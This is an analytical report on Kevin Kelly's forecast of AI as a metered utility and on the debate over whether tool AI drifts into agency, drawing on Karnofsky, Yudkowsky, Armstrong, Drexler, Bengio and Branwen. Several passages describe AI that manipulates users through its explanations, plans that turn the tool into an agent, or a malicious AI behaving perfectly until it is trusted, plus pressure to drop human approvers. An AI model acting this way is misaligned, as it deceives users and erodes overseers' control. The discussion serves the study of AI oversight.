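# Kevin Kelly's forecast of AI as a cheap utility, and the objection that tools become agents

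## Kelly's forecast that AI would be sold like electricity

Kevin Kelly is an American technology writer who co-founded the magazine *Wired* in 1993, was its executive editor until 1999 and stayed on as editor-at-large. In October 2014 he forecast in the magazine that companies would sell artificial intelligence the way power companies sell electricity, as a cheap and rather dull metered service that every other business plugs into. He has restated and revised this idea ever since. Critics reply that if AI is useful enough to sell this way, competition and the way the systems learn will push it from giving answers to taking actions.

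Much of the dispute depends on what separates a tool from an agent. Tool AI computes and displays an answer but leaves every action to a person, as when a route planner shows the way and the driver steers. An agent chooses and carries out actions towards a goal over several steps, without a person approving each one. A self-driving car is an agent by this definition. In this report, "drift toward agency" refers to the critics' claim that tools tend to turn into agents step by step.

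Developers also train AI in two broadly different ways. In training by prediction, the system guesses a missing piece of existing data, such as the next word of a text, and the training procedure adjusts it when the guess is inaccurate. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions, and the procedure adjusts it according to the reward they earn. Many systems go through both.

### The 2014 article

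"The Three Breakthroughs That Have Finally Unleashed AI on the World" opens in an IBM laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York, with Watson, which won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. The original machine was about the size of a bedroom. By 2014 IBM was running several hundred copies of Watson on cloud servers and letting partner companies build products on it. Kelly described the symptoms of a disease he had once caught in India, and Watson returned a ranked list of guesses with the right answer, giardia, at the top. This is a very clear case of tool AI, since the program offers a list and somebody else decides what to do about it.

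Kelly then argues from three developments. The first is cheap parallel computing. Neural networks, the webs of simple computing units behind most modern AI, need many calculations at once, and ordinary processors did them one at a time. Graphics chips, developed for video games and cheap by 2005, could do them in parallel. In 2009 Andrew Ng and a team at Stanford found that, for a network with 100 million adjustable connections, a cluster of these chips could do in a day what had taken several weeks. The second development is data. Kelly writes that even a well-written chess program needs at least a thousand games of practice to play well, and the web had accumulated comparable practice material on nearly everything else. The third is better algorithms. Researchers had learned to stack networks in layers, so that one layer picks out an eye, the next a pair of eyes, and a later one a whole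 face. In 2006 Geoffrey Hinton, then at the University of Toronto, found a way to tune the layers that made the stack learn faster, and named it deep learning.

These premises give decent support to the claim that AI would keep improving, but much less to any claim about how people would buy it. Kelly based that part of the forecast on a comparison with Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing power over the internet in whatever amount a customer needs. He predicted that AI would be "cheap, reliable, industrial-grade digital smartness running behind everything", and that people would notice it mainly when it went down. Customers would get "as much IQ as you want but no more than you need". Engineers would add intelligence to whatever they had once electrified, so Kelly's business plan for the next 10,000 start-ups was "Take X and add AI."

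Several of Kelly's forecasts are specific enough to check. He predicted that within ten years, by late 2024, 99 percent of the AI that people dealt with, directly or indirectly, would be narrowly specialized. The passage reprinted in History of Information's *Three Breakthroughs that Finally Unleased AI on the World* gives examples, such as software that could translate any language but do little else, or "drive a car, but not converse." He also predicted that Google's main product would be AI rather than search by 2024. He expected two or three large, general-purpose cloud AIs to dominate the market, because an AI with more users gets smarter, a smarter AI attracts more users, and rivals who start late cannot catch up. He thought buyers would want "artificial smartness" rather than a humanlike mind. He considered self-awareness a distraction in a car or a diagnostic program, so he expected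 vendors to advertise their most expensive services as consciousness-free.

Kelly's forecast of a market ruled by two or three general-purpose AIs is hard to reconcile with his forecast that 99 percent of AI will be narrow. Under the electrical analogy, both could be true. A few companies would run general systems, like power stations, and everyone else would use them through products that do one job each, like toasters. But Kelly wrote of "narrowly focused software brains", and a single-purpose product that runs on a general brain does not have a narrow one. His account of the economics also favours general brains. He described Watson as passing whatever one copy learned to all the others, and a company that can pool learning like that has little reason to keep its brains separate.

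The former IBM executive Irving Wladawsky-Berger, writing a month after the article came out, placed Kelly "firmly in the AI-as-a-tool camp". That label fits if a tool is anything that extends human abilities, as electricity and cars do, which is how Wladawsky-Berger used the word. It is doubtful under the stricter definition. Kelly distinguished narrow systems from general ones and unconscious systems from conscious ones, but neither distinction separates tools from agents. The self-driving car, one of his favourite specialists, is narrow and unconscious, yet it is also an agent because it steers without asking. Kelly did praise "centaur" chess, in which a human player can overrule the program. But he never says in the article that AI on tap will only give answers, though readers could easily infer that from the word "utility".

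### Earlier and later versions

Kelly had described the idea five years earlier, in 2009, when the website Edge asked scientists and writers its annual question, which that year was what would change everything. His answer, *A New Kind of Mind*, predicted cheap and ubiquitous AI that people would apply wherever they now apply electricity. He expected people to waste it on vending machines, shoes, tax returns and pulse meters, just as they had wasted earlier forms of power. In his view, the change depended on how far the added intelligence spread, and it did not have to be superhuman or even humanlike. He took to writing it in lower case, as "ai", to mark it as something in the background.

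In 2009, though, Kelly wanted AI to be free, like a commons, rather than metered. He thought it would grow out of the web, which learned a little every time somebody made or clicked a link. A standalone mind, in his view, would be at a disadvantage because it could not learn from everyone at once. Five years later he still expected background intelligence with increasing returns, but he now thought a handful of companies would supply it.

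His 2016 book *The Inevitable* repeats the three breakthroughs almost word for word, as shown in the excerpt StartupNation published as *Wired Magazine Co-Founder Talks Major Artificial Intelligence Breakthroughs* (2016). The *Wired* article had used the verb "cognitize" for adding machine intelligence to an existing thing. The book instead has a chapter called "Cognifying", and "cognify" is the term that remained in use.

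In his TED talk of the same year, *How AI Can Bring On a Second Industrial Revolution*, Kelly argued that the change was coming whatever anyone preferred, because technologies have tendencies that derive from the physics of wires, switches and electrons. He compared these tendencies to rain falling into a valley, where nobody can predict a single drop's path but everybody knows it will go down. Telephones were inevitable in this sense, though the iPhone was not. Kelly considered making things smarter another such tendency, and described it with the history of electric power. A farmer adds electricity to a hand pump to get an electric pump, then adds AI to get a smart pump. Drivers already command 250 horses with the flick of a switch, he said, and the self-driving car will add 250 minds. He told the audience they could already buy AI from Google for six cents per 100 hits.

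Kelly's raindrop analogy is vivid but weak as an argument, because it gives no way to tell which direction is downhill before the water has run. Critics can use the same analogy to argue that AI drifts toward agency. Parts of the talk also help their case. Kelly mentioned AlphaGo, which had just beaten one of the world's best players at the board game Go, and a Google system that had learned to play video games. Both learned largely by reinforcement learning, which is not among the three breakthroughs. He also proposed that people keep inefficient pursuits, such as science, art and each other's company, while any task they can define in terms of efficiency or productivity "goes to the bots", which would then be doing more than displaying answers.

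### Why there is no ladder

In April 2017 Kelly argued against the rival view, in which one AI outgrows human intelligence and takes over. *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), better known by its subtitle, "The Myth of a Superhuman AI", lists five assumptions behind that fear and counters each one. Kelly argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no definite meaning. Human minds are not general-purpose, and AIs will not be either. Cost will limit the reproduction of human thought in other media. No dimension of intelligence is infinite. Intelligence is also only one ingredient of progress, because cells grow no faster for a brilliant biologist than for a dull one.

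The first two support the utility thesis most. Kelly asks the reader to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a squirrel, an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla. He thinks nobody can, because each animal has its own mix of abilities. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human could do, but is dim in other respects. A calculator is excellent at arithmetic and useless at everything else. If minds differ like this, they can't be ranked on a single scale, so there is no level above the human one for an AI to reach.

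The commercial point follows from an engineer's maxim, "You cannot optimize every dimension." A general-purpose mind does many things passably, but a specialist does each of them better. Businesses will therefore buy particular kinds of thinking for particular jobs, as they buy pumps and drills, and no single system will do all the work.

Even if intelligence has many dimensions, a system could still beat people on every dimension they care about. Kelly denied that one would appear, citing the trade-off maxim and a comparison with machinery: after 200 years of industry, no one machine outdoes an average human at everything physical. These grounds are suggestive at best. We would have to build the software to find out whether being good at chemistry must make it worse at translation. The argument also fits poorly with the comparison to electricity that it is meant to protect. Electricity can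 be metered because it is a single quantity, and "as much IQ as you want" treats intelligence as a single quantity too. If intelligence is a symphony, as Kelly likes to put it, it has no unit like the kilowatt-hour in which it could be sold.

The essay isn't directly relevant to agency, either, because a narrow system can act on its own and a very broad one might only answer questions.

Others share Kelly's doubts about generality. In the abstract of their 2026 paper *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder, Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv ask whether humans are "truly general" and call artificial general intelligence a flawed concept for describing the future of AI. The blog New Savanna reproduced the abstract in *The intelligent AI-based instruments of the future* (2026).

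### Agents in the background

By 2026 Kelly was writing mostly about large language models (LLMs), and he credited them with more breadth than the specialized AIs he had forecast in 2014. "One LLM can deliver a whole country of PhD experts," he wrote that February in *Three Modes of Cognition* (2026), on his blog The Technium. He divided cognition into knowledge, a feel for the physical world, and continuous learning, and thought machines had plenty of the first, a little of the second and almost none of the third. He considered the lack of continuous learning a major reason AI agents had not replaced human workers, because people improve on the job, while corrections to a model don't carry over to the next conversation.

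Specialized AIs remain useful in this scheme because many jobs need only part of the mixture. Driving takes mainly physical sense, and answering questions takes mainly knowledge. Kelly holds the same view of robots. He has bet that robots will not beat the best human basketball players by 2040, and in an essay about the bet on The Technium, he predicts that a general humanoid robot will not be very useful. He expects engineers to build separate machines to restock shelves, clean and cook.

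Kelly's *Quiet, My Exoself*, from June 2026, describes an assistant that listens to its owner all day, gives advice, remembers everything and does "simple errands". The errands make it an agent, though a modest one. Kelly sketches four relationships that people might have with such an assistant. In one of them it is almost a parent, and they often trust its judgment over their own.

Kelly went further in a talk in China on 22 September. The Chinese news site Sina reported the talk in *凯文·凯利：未来五年，99%的AI可能不会直接面对人类* ("Kevin Kelly: Within five years, 99 percent of AI may not face humans directly", 2026). According to Sina, he expects most AI to be agents that call on other agents. These agents would ask for prices, negotiate, place orders and settle accounts without human involvement. People would deal with one or two assistants at the top and never see the hundreds or thousands underneath. As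 an early example, he described his son and his son's friends, AI engineers in Silicon Valley who no longer write code all day but each manage six to ten agents, setting goals and checking results. Kelly also guessed that within five years more money might flow through the agents' economy than through the human one. That last prediction is extravagant, though he did say that his predictions could be wrong. He also said that people would stop using the personal assistant as a tool and start living alongside it.

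In 2014, Kelly forecast that 99 percent of the AI people met would be narrow. In 2026, he used the same figure for the share of AI that people will not meet at all.

In "Most Improbable Agent of You", an October essay on The Technium, Kelly accepts that a very few organisations now hold most of the power in AI, much as he had forecast, and that their leading models are generalists. He thinks this will pass. By his estimate, the cost of a given capability halves every six or seven months, so within a few years a model as good as today's best could run on a device at home, and within about a decade an individual could afford to train one from scratch. Kelly would much rather have a billion AIs running the world than three or four. If he is right, a good part of the supply will look more like a generator in the basement than a connection to the grid. That is a real departure from his 2014 position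 and nearly the reverse of his 2009 view of standalone minds.

"Swarm Intelligence", of 12 October, looks fifty years ahead and is much closer to Kelly's earlier writing. In its forecast, AI has become like air. Thousands of species of artificial mind, most of them built for boring and niche tasks, work together inside vehicles, buildings and kitchens, and people notice them only when something fails. The *Wired* article had described AI in nearly the same way, as invisible until it blinks off, but in "Swarm Intelligence" the parts also trade, negotiate and build reputations among themselves.

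*New Units of Knowledge*, which Kelly published on 9 November 2026, adds prices to the forecast. In it, everyone has a "magic genie" that carries out chores on request, and one person's genie hires another's when the other is cheaper, faster or better at the job. Kelly no longer hopes for free AI, which he says "will never be costless". After years of comparing AI to electricity, he also concedes that it may not be a "normal technology", the phrase the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use in arguing that AI will spread and behave much as earlier inventions did.

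Kelly now expects enormous numbers of agents but still pictures them as infrastructure. He appears not to have answered the drift objection directly. He comes closest in two pieces about living with these machines, both of which assume that they will act. In "A Catechism for Robots", which he drafted in April 2026 for machines with "a large dose of autonomy", he instructs them to heed humans who are doing good and to challenge those who intend harm. In "Swarm Intelligence", he recommends fences, permissions and constant intervention, an approach closer to gardening than engineering, and admits that nobody has a practical way to assign blame when interactions between AIs cause harm.

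## The case that capable AI can remain a tool

Kelly more or less assumed that AI supplied as a utility would serve its buyers the way electricity does. Two years before the *Wired* article, Holden Karnofsky had argued for a stricter version of that assumption. Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and he had looked into the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute warned that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do any intellectual work a person can, might destroy humanity unless its makers gave it the right objective. Karnofsky thought the institute took for granted that an AGI would be an agent, and he saw no reason why it had to be.

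### The Google Maps argument

The idea grew out of a phone call in May 2011 with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who took the institute's warnings seriously, and the emails that followed. *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) records both. Karnofsky asked why a computer that could calculate how the world would respond to different actions couldn't simply report the results. Tallinn answered that the calculation itself had to be safe, since a powerful program might take over the planet's resources to work out its answer or test it. Karnofsky replied with a two-line program that predicts the result of a hypothetical action and prints the prediction.

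Within a week Karnofsky had expanded this into something like a route planner. The program turns the user's request into an objective, U. It has a fixed body of data, D, and a fixed list of possible actions. For each action a, it predicts an outcome, f(a, D), and scores it, U(f(a, D)). It then reports the highest-scoring action, along with a display of what would happen at different times and under different conditions. Karnofsky thought that only the prediction function, f, would need abilities beyond those of existing people and computers.

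Karnofsky published the argument on 11 May 2012 as the second objection in a long essay, "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute". A reader of the forum LessWrong reposted that part for separate discussion as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012). Karnofsky's main example is Google Maps, which scores routes by distance, likely traffic and other factors, and displays the best one. It plans routes much better than he does, but a user who dislikes a route can ignore it or change the settings.

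In Karnofsky's scheme, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the data. An agent then executes that action. A tool instead summarises the calculation, including the action, the effects it would probably have along the way, and other actions that scored well. Karnofsky mentioned Watson, the IBM machine that Kelly later visited. Watson gave its answers directly on *Jeopardy!*, but IBM could just as easily have it list its top candidate answers with their scores.

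Karnofsky had two reasons for thinking that programmers could separate scoring actions from executing them. Practically all existing software either ran as a tool or easily could. He also had an intuition, in which he was "not highly confident", that intelligence consists of considering and scoring possible actions, which happens before acting. If programmers can find the scoring in the code, they can leave out the instructions to carry out the actions.

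Such a tool was supposed to be safe. A program that isn't instructed to bring anything about has no reason to deceive its reader, so Karnofsky distinguished it from an "oracle", which the institute tended to picture as a dangerous agent locked in a box. A person also sees the plan before anything happens. The forum post *Tools versus agents* illustrates this with an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and comes up with two plans, one to kill everybody and the other to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. An agent that scored the first plan higher would carry it out, but anyone reading a tool's list would reject it.

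Karnofsky's own answers to objections allow the tool some agency. He answered the objection that a tool would have to go out and collect data by saying that it could treat its data as fixed and explain what more it needed. But he added that developers could gradually let it skip steps of human review once those steps had proved reliable. A procedure he sketched later that year also ends with more automation once the tool has reliably produced safe plans. Tool AI's best-known defender was therefore recommending a gradual move toward agency, and his tool looks more like a way of testing an AI than a permanent design.

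Karnofsky had also granted Tallinn that such a tool would be "an enormously dangerous entity", since it would serve any owner's aims, including taking over the world. Tallinn worried that somebody would connect it to a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queries the tool for the best next step and then takes it. He imagined one that queries the tool for which data packets to send over the internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that adding such a loop would probably be easy. Tallinn also pointed out that rival owners would want to cut the time their systems spent waiting for a person. Karnofsky accepted this too but thought it mattered little, since the first unscrupulous owner to switch one on would probably win anyway.

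These admissions don't affect whether the tool itself is safe, but they limit what Karnofsky can claim about the world. In 2012 he called tool AI the right "default picture" of AGI, though he did not argue that tools would outcompete agents. He wrote that people who built agents to grab power would also ignore the institute's safety theories, and that the remedy would be security measures to stop them.

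### What the planner has to contain

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, thought tool AI sounded simple only because Karnofsky had described it in English. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky (2012) went through the program from the emails and found four parts that nobody knew how to build: one to understand what the user wants, one to model the world well enough to predict consequences, one to find good plans without examining every possible plan, and one to explain the chosen plan to a person.

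The planning part shows the difficulty best. Google Maps doesn't examine every route. A standard method, A* search, uses an estimate of the remaining distance to decide which routes to explore, and faster variants may return a route somewhat worse than the best. Harder problems have no such convenient estimate. Anyone can check that a sequence of moves solves a Rubik's Cube, but according to Yudkowsky, researchers spent 15 years proving that at least one position needs 20 or more moves, and another 15 finding a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. They did this by inventing new algorithms. A planner that outdid them would have to do original computer science and write its own code.

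Karnofsky's "calculate" step already contains most of what would make an AGI powerful and hard to predict, though it looks like a run down a fixed list. This seriously weakens the claim of simplicity. It weakens the claim of safety much less, because an agent would need the same planner and would also act on its results. Yudkowsky allowed that tool AI might turn out to be the best design, but argued that the choice would take specialists of the kind his institute employed.

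His objection to the last step, the explanation, is more damaging. If someone asks a chess computer such as IBM's Deep Blue why it recommends a pawn move, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a tool proposes a DNA sequence for a protein meant to cure cancer, people may be unable to verify that the protein will fold as predicted. After a dozen such answers they are approving plans on faith, and the human check that was supposed to make the tool safe provides little protection.

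This defeats the claim of safety for at least some plans. People can check certain plans without understanding them, as when a laboratory makes the protein and tests it on cells. But the only full test of a strategy for winning a war or rebuilding an economy is to carry it out.

The obvious repair, requiring plans that people can understand, means the program has to predict how readers will react to its explanations and choose explanations partly by their effects. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a forum member, Viliam Bur, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that death is near and unavoidable. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which makes the prediction true and removes the disease at no cost. No one told the program to harm anybody. It selected an answer that scored well, and the answer worked by changing what the patient did.

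Karnofsky responded in the comments under the reply that the explanation could be kept mechanical. The program would print its plan by a fixed method that had no objective of its own, answer questions about the plan's effects, and contain no code for carrying it out. In another thread, *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"*, a participant similarly argued that a tool would choose its answer separately from the way it presented that answer. The participant admitted that each such detail made it harder to believe that nearly all powerful AI would fit the description.

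Yudkowsky replied that a fixed method can't pick out the effects worth mentioning, because every action has countless consequences. A plan to free up computer storage might work by overwriting everybody's music collection, and the program would have no basis for listing this effect without information that people value music. Karnofsky's proposed tool therefore risks manipulating its users if it tailors explanations to them, and burying or omitting the important part if it doesn't. The problem is mild for a route planner, because programmers who understand roads have worked out in advance what drivers need to see, but it becomes severe when a system has to explain plans on any subject.

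Yudkowsky also disputed that tools were the default. Computers reallocate memory without a user's approval, cars adjust their fuel mix, factory robots move without first suggesting the motion to a worker, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People just notice the software that gives advice. This counts against Karnofsky's forecast but doesn't affect whether a tool would be safe.

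### When the best plan is an agent

Stuart Armstrong (2014), in *Tools want to become agents*, found a problem in the plans themselves. If somebody asks a tool for the best realistic plan to achieve a goal, a good plan will make efficient use of the owner's resources, such as money, energy and influence. The AI is also one of those resources, and may be the most effective. For almost any goal, then, the top-scoring plan is likely to include turning the AI into an agent with that goal. This step need not be explicit. The plan might involve copying the software into another system, or arranging for people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

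A planner that ranks plans by efficiency will rank automation highly, so Armstrong's argument doesn't require the tool to want anything, despite the title. One commenter objected that if you ask Google Maps the way to Tunbridge Wells, it doesn't send you to Timbuktu, so a tool told to suggest a plan and stop would do just that. Armstrong answered that the plan could still include an agent, even if the tool stopped after suggesting it. He also called his argument "somewhat weaker" than a related one about AI goals, and said that how far it held outside toy examples was still an open question.

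On its own, the argument doesn't defeat the claim of safety, because a person who reads "make me an agent" can say no. It becomes a more serious threat to that claim when combined with Yudkowsky's point about plans that nobody can follow, since a reviewer may then miss the agent in a long plan. Or the owner may simply read the proposal, understand it and agree. Another commenter asked what would stop people from adding agency to a tool gradually, when every small addition looks sensible. Armstrong's thought experiment doesn't address that question, and Karnofsky's plan to phase out human review is an example of how reasonable such additions can look.

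### What Karnofsky gave up

In the comments under Yudkowsky's reply, Karnofsky agreed that computers may model the world in ways people can't recognise and that displaying such a model was not a trivial problem, but he said that ordinary software developers had repeatedly solved problems like it. Yudkowsky brought up the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict which films people would like. It blended 107 algorithms, and he doubted that anyone could say why it recommended a particular film. Karnofsky guessed that its makers had good interfaces for finding out, but he found it plausible that AGI would need a very different approach from normal software.

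He conceded much more in 2016, when he was running the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) summarises the change, and a longer companion document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), gives the reasons. He had once suspected that AI researchers ignored the institute because they had a good counterargument, probably the distinction between tools and agents. But when Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* drew wide attention to the subject in 2014, he saw no researchers making that argument.

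As he learned more about the technology, he also came to think that with reinforcement learning, an effective agent might be much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. Reinforcement learning and deep learning together also made it extremely hard to see how a program reached its results. He still thought the tool approach had potential, but he now saw a greater risk that it would prove infeasible.

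This concession concerns the central assumption of the 2012 argument, that developers could find the scoring step in the code and leave out the execution step. A neural network that has learned to act by trial and reward may not have separate steps. Large language models have since restored part of the separation, now between the model and the software around it. The model produces text, and the software determines whether a person reads that text or a computer runs it as a command. Karnofsky was right that the execution step can be left off, though turning it on takes little work, as Tallinn argued.

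Opinion was still divided in April 2023, when a forum thread asked *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*. One participant thought Karnofsky's narrow claim, that AI need not be an agent, had described the systems of the day quite well. Another thought developers were heading for agents by default. By July 2025, Karnofsky had joined the AI company Anthropic. In an interview with Robert Wiblin that month, he said that an AI with bad intentions might do best to behave perfectly and wait, because people would put it in charge of more and more.

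### Services instead of a single mind

Later defenders of the tool view mostly stopped relying on a sharp distinction between calculating and acting. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, started from how companies develop AI. His report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), written for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, describes a world of AI "services", each of which delivers a bounded result, such as a translation or a component design, using limited time and resources. As AI automates more of the research behind these services, new ones arrive faster. Eventually the services together can do anything a general agent could, and they can handle an unfamiliar task by developing a new service for it. The improvement takes place across many laboratories and products, so no single system has to rewrite itself or pursue its own goals.

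This resembles Kelly's world of specialists, but Drexler pays more attention to agency. Some of his services act, so they are agents under the strict definition. He considers a single general agent with open-ended goals unnecessary. He also partly answers Yudkowsky's point about explanations. Developers can train an adviser to give good advice without training it to get that advice accepted, and they can use separate systems to criticise its plans before people choose. That should make manipulation less likely, though people still have to trust the critics when they can't evaluate the plan themselves.

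Drexler is making a forecast as well as a recommendation. He expects services to come before general agents, and he thinks a general agent would then offer buyers little they couldn't already get, although he accepts that somebody might build one. The forecast depends heavily on how cheaply people can combine services. If a customer has to hire staff to connect forty of them, a single system that does the connecting offers something worth paying for.

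### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists whose phrase "normal technology" Kelly now doubts, base their case on how institutions behave rather than how software is designed. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, argues that AI methods spread through the economy much more slowly than they are invented. Some of their best evidence comes from software that predicts crime risk, insurance risk or the mistreatment of children. These predictions have serious consequences for people, and most of the programs use decades-old statistics, usually simple regression on a few hand-picked factors. Modern methods such as transformers, the networks behind large language models, are "nowhere to be found" in these programs.

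Narayanan and Kapoor consider safety a major reason for the delay, because developers can't easily anticipate how a complex model will behave in every setting where people might use it. Their example is a program from the medical software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but did far worse in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor expect experiences like this to keep people in charge, because a system that its owner can't control makes too many mistakes to be worth buying. Much of people's work would then be specifying, monitoring and limiting what AI does, with methods such as audits, automatic cut-offs and narrow permissions.

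Narayanan and Kapoor present their thesis as a description, a prediction and a recommendation, so they do expect AI under human control to win in the market. But this AI is a tool in a loose sense, because a system that acts within narrow permissions while somebody monitors it is still an agent if nobody approves each step. Their evidence is also strongest where mistakes are serious and public. It is weaker for work such as programming, where a customer can often run the result, see that it fails and try again. If unreliability is what holds agents back, it will hold them back less as they improve. In a guide to the essay that September, the two explained that by "normal" they did not mean mundane or predictable.

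### A scientist without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, takes nearly the opposite view of the market. He and twelve co-authors wrote *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) because companies were already racing to build agents. The main parts of their alternative, "Scientist AI", are a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. Both track their uncertainty, so when several theories fit the evidence, the answer reflects all of them. The system is meant to explain the world without having goals in it, whereas today's chatbots learn to imitate and please people.

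Karnofsky's tool removes only the execution step, while this predictor also removes the planner. Armstrong's argument is much weaker here, because the system isn't searching for the most efficient way to achieve anything. Tallinn's argument still largely applies, because someone could repeatedly ask the predictor which action would most probably bring about a certain result and have another program carry out the answers. Developers also have yet to show that they can train a very capable predictor without it acquiring goals.

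Bengio and his co-authors suggest using Scientist AI for research and as a guardrail for other companies' agents. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that an agent's next action will cause harm and block the action if the probability is too high. That is a sensible use, but it makes the non-agent part of systems that act without a person approving each step. They argue that people should build Scientist AI but don't predict that it will outsell agents. In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero to develop the design, and made it a non-profit to keep it away from commercial pressure.

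## Why competition and learning may turn tools into agents

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), by the pseudonymous independent researcher Gwern Branwen, examines the commercial pressure that Bengio hoped to keep away from LawZero. The essay, which has been revised several times, makes two arguments in reply to Karnofsky's claim that a tool could be extraordinarily useful without acting. The economic argument is that agents are worth more to buyers because they deliver results rather than advice. The intelligence argument is that agents will also be smarter, because a system that chooses its own actions can learn and compute more efficiently.

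The "want" in the title refers to pressure on people, not a desire in the software. The builders and buyers of a route planner, for example, keep finding cases where a little more autonomy would save time or money, and a company that refuses to add it may lose business to one that adds it.

### The price of a human in the loop

Branwen starts from the idea that people want results more than advice. Drivers accept directions, but "we want to be at our destination without doing any driving". An investor would likewise rather have the profit than a stock tip that is useful for only a few microseconds.

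A human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve or carry out a step before a process continues, also limits how fast the process can go. Branwen explains this with Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster. If h is the human's share of the original time, and the machine does the rest s times faster than before, then

speedup = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

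The speedup stays below 1/h, however large s becomes. In Branwen's example, a person overseeing a high-frequency trading program accounts for half the delay in each decision, so better software can never make the trading more than twice as fast. This is a severe disadvantage against a rival who has removed the overseer.

The pressure to drop human approval grows as the machine gets faster, even if the approver's speed stays the same. Suppose a job takes 60 minutes, including 6 minutes of human approval, so h is 0.1. Dropping the approval saves only a tenth of the time. With a machine 10 times faster, the other 54 minutes shrink to 5.4 and the job takes 11.4 minutes, so dropping approval would make it 2.1 times as fast. With a machine 100 times faster than the original, the job takes 6.54 minutes, nearly all of it spent on approval, and dropping approval would make it about 12 times as fast.

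This calculation leaves out mistakes, which are the reason for having an approver. Suppose, again for illustration, that each approval costs $10 and each error the approver catches would have cost $2,000. Approval is then worth keeping if the approver catches an error in more than 0.5 percent of runs. At 1 percent, approval prevents an average of $20 in losses per run, but at 0.1 percent it prevents only $2. Liability and regulation make removing the approver more expensive. If an unsupervised system added $15 a run in expected legal costs, the owner would keep the approver even at the 0.1 percent rate.

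Amdahl's law also describes one job at a time. A firm with a thousand insurance claims waiting can hire more approvers to work in parallel, so it pays more in wages but need not process fewer claims per day. The law matters most when delay loses money, as in trading, or when each step depends on the one before.

Owners will therefore probably stop requiring approval first where errors are rare and cost little, and keep requiring it longest where a single error could ruin them. Better machines make fewer errors, so an approver has less to catch. But owners may also trust them with bigger jobs, where an error can cost more. If a $2 million error occurred in 0.1 percent of runs, owners would be justified in spending up to $2,000 to review each run.

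An owner could compromise by having a person review only one job in twenty. The average job on the faster machine would then take about 0.84 minutes instead of 6.54. This would keep most of the speed, and most of the protection if the owner can tell which jobs are risky. But the system would complete the other nineteen jobs without approval, so it would be an agent.

Branwen doubts that the human approver stays useful for long. He argues that people who mostly approve a machine's choices lose the skill to judge them, like drivers who follow GPS directions. They may eventually introduce more errors than they catch, as happened in centaur chess. He also argues that human error now causes most airline accidents, so a pilot overseeing an autopilot may not make flying safer. But accident statistics leave out the flights on which a pilot corrected the autopilot and landed safely, which weakens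 the aviation example.

Branwen's military example is more worrying. The US Air Force struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones, and he saw signs that operational pressure was turning their approval into a formality. In a forum comment about five years after the essay, he considered his prediction confirmed, citing reports that autonomous drones might already have killed people in Libya and the Pentagon's retreat from promises that a human would authorise every action. Courts and insurers have much less influence over an army at war than over a bank, so an army at war probably faces the least pressure to keep a human approver.

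Branwen accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents in some places, "but the pressure will always be there". That seems right, though we can't infer from it how strong the pressure is in any particular business.

### Whether acting makes a system smarter

Branwen considers the intelligence argument more important, because it would apply even to a buyer who only wanted answers. Part of it is what he calls a "trivial proof" that the best possible agent performs at least as well as the best possible tool. An agent can do everything a tool can, since it can choose to do nothing except report an answer, and the best agent does better when other actions would help.

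The proof is valid but establishes rather little. As Branwen acknowledges, it allows a tie between tools and agents. It also compares the best possible systems without counting what they cost to train, whereas a developer wants the best system a fixed budget will buy. Branwen admits elsewhere in the essay that agents are harder to build and may need much more computation.

Training may also fail to find an excellent agent even if one exists. The essay gives the example of *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game whose rewards are so rare that a program exploring at random almost never gets one. Branwen says such a program "might as well not be an agent".

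The proof also ignores safety. An agent that could limit itself to answering questions may not do so. Branwen assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting, but people worry about agents because they might not learn this, and some of the mistakes an agent might learn from would be disasters.

Better support comes from research on active learning, in which a program chooses the examples it learns from. Suppose a program has to find a cut-off between 0 and 1, where the right label is "no" below it and "yes" above it. If the program receives labels for random points, it needs about 1,000 to locate the cut-off to within 0.001. If it can choose the points, it gets the label for the midpoint, discards the half that can't contain the cut-off, and repeats. Ten labels narrow the range to 1/1,024. In general, reaching an error of ε takes roughly log₂(1/ε) labels instead of roughly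 1/ε. Branwen takes this result from a survey by the computer scientist Burr Settles.

The saving is this large because the problem has only one dimension and the labels are always correct. Branwen calls it a toy problem, but the advantage also exists in harder cases. A collection of random robot-arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, so a program could not learn to pick anything up from them, however long it studied them. A robot can improve by trying its best guess, seeing how close it came and trying again.

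AlphaGo, which Kelly mentioned in his TED talk, learned in both ways. It first learned to predict human players' moves, which made it about as good as a professional. Playing against itself then made it superhuman, partly because it reached positions that had never come up in human games. Branwen notes that Go programs trained only on human games could be helpless against certain very bad strategies, because no competent human had ever played them.

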